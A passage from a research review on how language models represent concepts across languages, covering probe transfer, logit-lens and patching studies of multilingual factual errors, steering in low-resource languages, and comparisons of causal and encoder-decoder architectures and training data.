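while the distance between the classes only shrinks from 2 to 1.996. Such a small tilt can therefore correct a large offset, but it would rarely correct a rotation. After the two extra passes, probes still did worse on Japanese than on the other languages, though by less than before, so Japanese probably differs in direction as well.

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better, with Japanese probes doing well on the other three languages in Olmo's middle layers. Ramos Fernandez suggests that English, Spanish and Dutch probes rely partly on shared script and related words, which don't help in Japanese, while a Japanese probe has to rely on a more general signal. The labels may also contribute. Annotators had changed 13 per cent of the labels on the Japanese pairs, and Olmo's Japanese probes transferred less well when fitted on the original labels.

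Tiny Aya answered much better than Olmo in Japanese, but its probes transferred worse than Olmo's before the extra passes. A model can therefore answer well in several languages even if an English probe doesn't work unchanged in all of them. The model can learn a suitable readout for each language, which a frozen probe can't do.

### Facts that go missing in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found failures at the output stage in a different task, factual recall. They asked Llama 2 7B and the much smaller BLOOM-560M for 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada, in up to 12 languages. In Llama 2, 89 per cent of correct answers overlapped between English and Spanish, but only 62 per cent between English and Chinese.

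When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 answered "Toronto". Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and found the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers. They then took all the questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and tracked the rank of three words through the layers: the right answer in that language, its English equivalent and the wrong answer that the model gave. On average, both versions of the right answer rose in the middle layers, as they do when the model answers correctly. The wrong answer overtook them only in the last layers, after about layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2.

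The selection of questions favours this explanation because it excludes every fact the model fails to recall in English. An average can also hide a minority of cases where the right answer never appears. The lens can't distinguish an English word from a language-neutral concept, but here either would mean the model had retrieved the fact.

To test whether the last layers cause the errors, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear map for each language:

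f(h_n) = W h_n + b ≈ h_N

Here h_n and h_N are the activations at a late layer n and at the final layer. W and b were estimated from 25 correctly answered questions for each of 20 relations, such as "capital of". The map therefore approximates what the last layers do when the model answers correctly.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
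| Fine-tuning on the same number of examples | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Translating the top word that the lens finds at layer n | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The improvement is causal evidence that the last layers corrupt some answers that were recoverable from the layers just before them. The test included the correctly answered questions used for fitting, but these can't explain the gain because the original model had already got them right.

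The shortcut removes only about 16 per cent of Llama 2's errors and 15 per cent of BLOOM's. Some of the remaining errors involve facts that the models don't know in any language. The shortcut may also start too late to recover some right answers. In Llama 2 it starts from layer 30, but the switch to the target language begins around layer 28. In BLOOM it starts from layer 21, and the switch begins around layer 19. The late start also makes the last row of the table a poor test of whether the model had the right English word, because that word has begun to fall in the ranking by layer 30.

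### Wrong answers that English activations repair

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) places the problem earlier. The study used multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. For each question, the researchers took the activation at one of the last two tokens of the English prompt and copied it into the same layer while the model processed the question in the other language.

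In a reading-comprehension test, Llama had 148 such failures in Italian. Copying the English activation at the second-to-last token in layer 14 corrected 68.9 per cent of them. This might have worked only because the activation contained the letter of the right answer, so Ravisankar and colleagues also copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. These corrected about 28 per cent. The remaining 41 points must come from something specific to the question.

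Copying the last token's activation in the final layers corrected nearly every answer, but this result is trivial because the model then outputs its English answer. Copying the second-to-last token's activation had less effect in late layers because the model had already passed the relevant information to the last token.

The results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the two tasks allow different failures. Llama 2 had to write "Ottawa" in Chinese, so it could fail when it switched languages. Llama 3.1 only had to choose a letter, and the letters were the same in every language, so its failures must have had a cause other than trouble finding the Italian word for an answer.

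The patching experiment doesn't show that the Italian activation lacked the answer. By layer 14, the English activation may already contain part of the solution, and patching would copy that part as well. The Italian run could have failed to compute the answer, or computed it but represented it in a direction that the later layers don't use. A probe fitted on Italian activations to predict the right answer would distinguish these two cases.

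Some of the 148 failures may also be bad luck. Llama answered 723 of the 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. If 148 were right only in English, 575 were right in both languages and 49 only in Italian. A model that is guessing will sometimes be right in one language and wrong in the other. Copying the English activation into the Italian run would then repair the failure by copying a lucky guess. Ravisankar and colleagues could test for this by copying Italian activations into the English run for the 49 questions that were right only in Italian. If this worked equally well, the English activations would have no special advantage.

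They also tested whether correct answers were linked to similarity to English. For each question, they checked whether the activation for a text was closer to the activation for its English translation than to the one for a mismatched English text. Questions that the model answered correctly in both languages passed these tests more often in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only 8. That is more than chance would produce, but it isn't the strong association that the paper's abstract claims.

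Language offsets may weaken this link. A stricter version of the test also required a text to be closer to its English translation than to a different text in its own language. At layer 14, 92.9 per cent of short Hindi stories passed the looser test and 64.9 per cent passed the stricter one. A language offset alone can make a text fail the stricter test, because it moves every Hindi text away from every English one without changing how the Hindi texts differ from one another.

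### What changes when a model improves in a language

Another way to find a weakness is to train a model further in one language and see which parts change. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* does this with small models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

A transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts its output, also through a small number of active features, so researchers can follow what the block computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer also help to predict the outputs of later blocks:

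z_ℓ = ReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ + a_ℓ)

m̂_k = Σ_(ℓ≤k) D_(ℓ→k) z_ℓ + c_k

Here h_ℓ is the input to the block at layer ℓ, and z_ℓ lists how strongly each feature is active. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix D_(ℓ→k) contains what each feature from layer ℓ adds to the predicted output m̂_k at layer k. This lets researchers graph which features activate which others, from the input words to the predicted next word.

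The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 12-layer model on Arabic, Chinese and German, adjusted the transcoder to each copy, and compared every feature's direction before and after. The directions changed most in the late layers. Most of the late-layer features that changed a lot made words in the language the copy was fine-tuned on more likely, and these features became stronger. In worked examples, switching on groups of them helped the model reach the right answer.

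The researchers conclude that the gaps come less from missing shared circuits than from tokenisation and weak activity in later layers. They also found that the tokeniser split Arabic words into so many pieces that the model used its layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them, even though the tokeniser had been trained on equal amounts of all five languages. Some groups of features in the middle layers were also weak.

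The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that caused the model's failures. Fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model to predict the next word, and the late layers influence that prediction most directly. They might therefore change most even if the main problem were poor understanding of Arabic. The researchers could test this by fine-tuning only the early layers in one run and only the late layers in another, then comparing how much the model improves.

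### Steering towards a sentiment in Javanese

Steering can fail at the output stage even if the direction is right, because the model also has to write a sensible sentence. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, built sentiment vectors by subtracting the average activation of negative words from that of positive words. They made one vector from English words and another from words in 11 languages, then added or subtracted each while models continued neutral sentences. They counted a continuation as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt.

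| Language | Gemma 3 4B: English vector | Gemma 3 4B: multilingual vector | Llama 3.2 3B: English vector | Llama 3.2 3B: multilingual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 94.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Indonesian | 82.3% | 82.0% | 38.6% | 37.0% |
| Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% | 19.6% | 20.4% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Javanese | 37.8% | 37.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Sundanese | 25.6% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

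Adding Javanese words to the vector made almost no difference in Javanese. This is weak evidence that a wrong direction is not the main problem, because Javanese was only one of 11 languages in the mix. A vector made from Javanese words alone would be a better test. Laurent and colleagues also note that sentiment vectors from different languages were closely aligned in Llama, which still responded poorly in Javanese and Sundanese.

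They suggest two reasons why a good direction might not be enough. In their review of earlier work, they argue that a model's weak command of a language limits steering however accurate the direction is. This is plausible, but they don't measure it separately. Based on their own results, they instead blame the size of the vector. In Gemma, the multilingual vector was about 5,000 long, compared with a typical length of about 2,000 for Javanese. At full strength, it could make the Javanese output incoherent.

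Trying much lower strengths would be an easy way to test the size explanation more fully. Laurent and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and even half of 5,000 is more than 2,000, although the actual change was smaller because they applied only part of the vector. If much lower strengths worked in Javanese, the vector was too long. If no strength worked, the model might not write Javanese well enough to express a sentiment. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because a sentence with the wrong sentiment, a switch to Indonesian and gibberish all count as failures.

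### Which failures are a loss of the concept

Linear probes give evidence that a concept is missing in a language only if probes fitted in that language fail at every reasonable layer and token. The best candidate is still the truth of Oriya statements about cities, for which Li and colleagues found almost no signal in Gemma-7B, although bad translations may be partly responsible.

Olmo's Japanese answers and Llama 3.2's judgements of Arabic claims are failures of access, because probes recovered useful information that the models' answers didn't reflect. The same is true of at least the factual errors that the linear shortcut corrected. Grammaticality in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B is a failure of access only in a narrower sense, because the English probe often failed to detect the concept but the model itself may use it without difficulty.

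The Italian reading questions and the Javanese steering results could reflect either a missing concept or one that is present but not used. The same uncertainty applies to the refusal of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, the most important case for safety, because Oppong and colleagues fitted no probes in those languages. If a Twi probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, developers could use it to flag harmful requests without retraining the model, but if it failed at every layer, they would first have to train the model on more Twi.

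## Whether architecture or training data makes the difference

The causal models that fail outside English were trained mostly on English text, while the translation encoders that do better were trained on sentences in many languages paired with their translations. Comparing Llama with NLLB-200 therefore changes the architecture, the mix of languages and the training task at once. A dash in the table marks a combination for which the previous sections have no evidence.

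| Architecture | Mostly English text | Many languages | Many languages, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Llama, OPT, Olmo | BLOOM, XGLM | EuroLLM |
| Encoder-only | – | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | – |
| Encoder-decoder | – | mT5 | NLLB-200 |

Arguments about architecture usually compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. Let G be the AUROC lost by using an English probe instead of one fitted in the test language. The difference between the two corners then splits into two parts:

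G(causal, English) − G(encoder-decoder, multilingual)
= [G(causal, English) − G(causal, multilingual)] + [G(causal, multilingual) − G(encoder-decoder, multilingual)]

The top bracket shows the effect of the data, and the bottom bracket shows the effect of the architecture. If the English-centric causal model loses 0.20 and the multilingual encoder-decoder loses 0.05, the total difference is 0.15, but we can't work out from these two numbers how much of it comes from each. For that we need a causal model trained on the same data as the encoder-decoder.

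A fair comparison would use the same documents, tokeniser, model size and amount of training, and would repeat each training run with several random seeds, because changing only the seed produces a different model. The training task is harder to match, but it isn't tied to the architecture. A causal model can learn to write a sentence followed by its translation, and an encoder-decoder can learn to repair damaged text in a single language. In *Is Encoder-Decoder Redundant for Neural Machine Translation?* (2022), a model that used one stack of layers to read the source and write the translation came within about 0.2 BLEU of an encoder-decoder in multilingual translation. Good translation therefore doesn't require a separate encoder, though BLEU doesn't measure how the two models represent concepts.

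### Languages separate more in causal models

The evidence for architecture comes mainly from Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which compares two causal models, BLOOM and mGPT, with the encoders multilingual BERT and XLM-R. All of them learned from dozens of languages, so mostly English training can't explain a difference between them. Basirat used 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages and measured how well a small neural network could identify the language from a token's activation:

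usable information = 1 − H(language | activation) / H(language)

H is the uncertainty about the language, so the measure is 0 if the activation contains no information about the language and 1 if it always identifies the language.

In the causal models, this information increased through the layers, and by the top layers of BLOOM the languages formed almost separate clusters. In the encoders, it decreased after the second layer and rose again only near the output. Basirat concludes that causal models mostly build a separate space for each language, while the middle layers of encoders mix language-specific and shared structure.

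Separate clusters don't imply separate concept directions, however, because language offsets alone can produce them. Basirat also found that the upper layers of causal models became better at predicting a word's language and part of speech together, and took this as a sign that they represent parts of speech within language-specific spaces. But the uncertainty about the pair is

H(language, part of speech) = H(language) + H(part of speech | language)

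Anything that makes the language easier to identify therefore makes the pair easier to predict, even if nouns and verbs don't differ along the same direction in every language. Fitting a part-of-speech probe in one language and testing it in another would show whether they share that direction.

The causal models also have more than twice as many parameters as the largest encoder, and they had seen fewer of the 21 languages in training. The encoders had seen all 21, mGPT 17 and BLOOM 8. This probably doesn't explain why the encoders separate languages less. Basirat found that a causal model separated the languages it had seen in training more than those it hadn't, so the encoders' wider coverage should have made them separate languages more. Architecture is a plausible reason, but so is the encoders' training task of restoring masked tokens. Neither encoder has a decoder or learned to translate,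 so the result applies to NLLB-200 only to the extent that reading in both directions matters.

### Five models trained on the same documents

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*. They trained five small models on the same United Nations documents and film subtitles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, with the same tokeniser and activation size. They froze the models and fitted probes for several tasks in each language. The table gives the probes' accuracy in English. Guessing would score about 33 per cent on inference, which has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral).

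| Architecture | Training task | Inference | Sentiment | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Translation | 60.5% | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| Encoder-decoder | Repairing damaged text | 48.6% | 42.9% | 78.9% |
| Encoder-only | Restoring masked tokens | 45.6% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Causal | Next token | 42.3% | 35.1% | 69.1% |
| Causal | Next token, in sentences followed by their translations | 38.4% | 29.7% | 63.0% |

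The effect of translation seems to depend on the architecture. In the encoder-decoder, training on translation raised inference accuracy by 12 points compared with training on text repair. But the causal model trained on translations did worse than the ordinary causal model on all three tasks. Translation may therefore produce better representations only when separate parts of the network process the source and generate the output.

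The probes read the last layer of each encoder and causal model. This may put the causal models at a disadvantage, so a middle layer would be fairer to them. Li, Ji and colleagues trained each model only once and call their evidence "tentative at best". The gaps narrowed when they fine-tuned all the parameters instead of only fitting a probe. The translation model then scored 62.0 per cent on English inference, and the masked-token encoder scored 59.4 per cent.

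The translation model's inference scores were nearly the same in all six languages, between 59.0 and 60.5 per cent, as we would expect if its encoder represented them in a common form. But the masked-token encoder's scores were also close together, though much lower. Similar scores are weak evidence of a shared direction because each probe was fitted and tested within a single language.

### Changing the data in causal models

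Other studies keep the causal architecture and vary the training data. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the researchers trained 12-layer models on mixtures with between 90 and 20 per cent English, dividing the rest equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each transcoder feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

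H = −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ / log 5

Here p_ℓ is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language ℓ. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

With every mixture, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Models can therefore develop shared middle layers whether their training data contains no English or is mostly English.

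Even in the mixture with 90 per cent English, each of the other languages made up 2.5 per cent of the text. That is almost 20 times the share of Chinese in Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't cover languages that a model has hardly seen. The score also doesn't show that the shared features represent concepts, since a feature that responds to full stops would score close to 1. However, the researchers found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers for particular prompts, such as one about the four seasons.

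The paper calls the shared space a "fundamental architectural property", but the models trained for it were all causal, so it can't show whether another architecture would share more or less. The smaller, four-layer models didn't show the pattern, which suggests that depth matters, but they were also trained on different text, a collection of simple stories.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) followed shared concepts through the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 26 saved versions of the model. Like Dumas and colleagues, they averaged a word's activations over translation prompts in many languages and inserted the average while the model translated a different word. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, so the output language couldn't contribute directly, as Chinese might have in the earlier experiment.

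For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally, even early in training. The earliest versions translated poorly and often copied the input, so their normal accuracy was easy to match. Some of the later gains had little to do with better translation. For example, the French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over languages that use different words for the two removed the ambiguity.

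Inserting concepts helped more when the output language had a larger share of the training text. It helped most for English, less for Chinese (3 to 4 per cent of the text) and least for Russian (2 to 3 per cent). In the last tenth of training, ordinary translation improved for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. EuroLLM's developers had just switched from translations paired mainly with English to translations among many languages, and Körner and colleagues think this helped. However, the developers had also cut the share of English from 50 to 32.5 per cent and raised the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34.4 per cent, so the new translations may not be the reason.

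They repeated the test on two larger causal models, the multilingual Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English collection that probably contains some text in other languages. The averaged activations worked in OLMo-2 too, but less well than in Apertus or the much smaller EuroLLM. In OLMo-2, activations from English prompts generally worked better than the average, but this advantage was much smaller in the multilingual models. Mostly English training therefore seems to weaken the shared space and centre it more on English, without eliminating it. The sharing scores of Holmström and colleagues also differed widely between causal models.

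### A second language changes the English concepts

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding one language. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tried to do so in *Double Trouble*, using 40 causal models with 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and the others on English and one of eight other languages. All 40 had the same architecture, tokeniser and training recipe.

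For each pair of models, they learned a rotation from 3,000 common English words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. For example, they measured where "wedding dress" lies between red and white. If x is the activation for a concept and u is the direction of a contrast, the disagreement between models a and b is the average over concepts of

|x_a·u_a − x_b·u_b|

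They then subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed. A result above zero means the second language made more difference than a new seed would. The table gives the median over the eight languages and lists the English-only model's number of training steps before the bilingual model's.

| What they matched | English steps | Total steps | Same English documents | Different English documents |
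|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The result was positive for every language in all four comparisons, and the differences were largest in the middle layers on average. So with the architecture fixed, the training data seem to change how a model represents concepts, even within English.

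However, the controls don't fully isolate the effect of adding a language, because adding one means either training for longer or using less English. Extra training could explain the difference in the top row, and less English could explain the difference in the bottom row. Comparing English-only models after 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how much the amount of training matters by itself. The size of the effect depends on the measure. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, the disagreement in the contextual activations exceeded seed variation by only 0.015 on average. They trained only one model per bilingual condition and didn't test whether a second language makes English probes transfer better.

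### Separate models matched by a rotation

Models trained separately on different languages can still share structure, which suggests that this structure doesn't arise only from one network processing every language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this on Goldfish, a family of small causal models that each learned a single language. For each pair of models across nine languages, they used about 4,000 translated sentences to learn a rotation from one model's activations to the other's. On new sentences, the rotated activation was closest to that of the correct translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation.

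Stray English text is unlikely to explain the match, since it made up at most 0.1 per cent of the other languages' training data. More flexible maps, which could also stretch the activations, found the right translation less often (about 81 per cent).

The team also tested whether activations from one model would work in another. They took the English model's activation at "France" in "The capital of France is", rotated it and inserted it at the country name in a German prompt about another country. They counted a success if this made "Paris" more likely. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated activations succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of cases. Activations from the target model succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. Random activations succeeded in about half, and unrotated English ones did worse than that.

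Zhou and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as flipping the model's prediction, because their measure counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if the model would still name a different city. They also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. Even so, the transfer is well above chance, and they learned the rotation that produces it from whole sentences rather than from country names.

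Causal models trained separately on different languages can develop similar structures without an encoder, translations, or any exposure to each other's languages. This complicates the case that either architecture or multilingual data makes the difference. But separate training doesn't give the models a common set of coordinates, so an English probe would be useless in the German model until someone rotated that model's activations. Joint training may therefore matter less for creating similar concepts than for placing them along the same directions.

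### Shared representations without shared skills

Joint training doesn't always achieve this, as *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) shows with an artificial task. Its "languages" are different ways of writing moves in the board game Othello. In the simplest version, each language has its own token for every square, but the meanings and grammar are identical. Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained a small causal model to predict legal moves in two such languages. They then trained a probe to read the board state from the model's activations in one language and tested it in the other. Unlike most probes discussed so far, theirs was a small neural network.

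The table gives the share of squares that the probe classified correctly as empty, black or white. "Anchor tokens" are tokens that appear in both languages.

| Second language | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One to three tokens per move | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Separate tokens for row and column | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

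Without anchors, the model represented the board differently in the two languages, even though it had plenty of text in each. A few shared tokens were enough to change this. Real languages have many potential anchors, such as numerals, names and punctuation, but languages in rare scripts have fewer. This suggests that tokenisation could harm transfer to a language like Amharic by leaving it with fewer anchors, as well as by breaking up its words.

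Models whose probes transferred well between languages could still fail to transfer what they learned. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned models with aligned representations on better data in one language, the models didn't improve in the other. The improvement carried over only if the models had learned to predict moves in a single output vocabulary, whatever the input language. This is probably because fine-tuning with separate vocabularies mainly improves the layers that produce one language's tokens. Translating many languages into English also gives them a common output, so this result fits the argument that the training task matters. But the models were causal, so a common output can help even without an encoder.

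### The missing test

The most direct test would be to take a causal model and an encoder-decoder trained on the same text, fit an English probe for the same concept in each, and apply both probes to other languages. No published study seems to have done this.

Google's Gemma models look like a convenient starting point for comparing architectures. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) presents T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder adapted from the causal Gemma, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes its successor. There seems to be no published comparison of how Gemma and T5Gemma represent concepts across languages.

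Comparing Gemma with T5Gemma would be useful but not decisive, because the training task changes along with the architecture. According to the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech system built on T5Gemma, one version of T5Gemma was trained on a mix of repairing damaged text, continuing a given passage and ordinary next-token prediction. T5Gemma may also have inherited much of its structure from Gemma, which would make the effect of the architecture look smaller than it is. Training the original Gemma further on the same text and tasks would partly control for the difference in training, but not for the inherited structure.

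A test that takes less computation is already possible, because Li, Ji and colleagues published the weights of their five models. Their inference questions are translations of the same sentence pairs, so a researcher could fit a probe on the English questions and apply it unchanged to the other five languages. Probing every layer would also remove the causal models' disadvantage. The test would compare architectures and training tasks, but it could not show whether English-centric or multilingual data makes a difference, because all five models were trained on the same mixture.

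Separating the effects of architecture, training data and training task would require new models. An encoder-decoder and a causal model can both learn to continue a passage from its beginning, so the task can stay the same while only the encoder-decoder reads that beginning in both directions. Training each architecture on a mostly English mixture and on a balanced one, with three random seeds for each combination, would take 12 models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, so a university group could run an experiment of this size.
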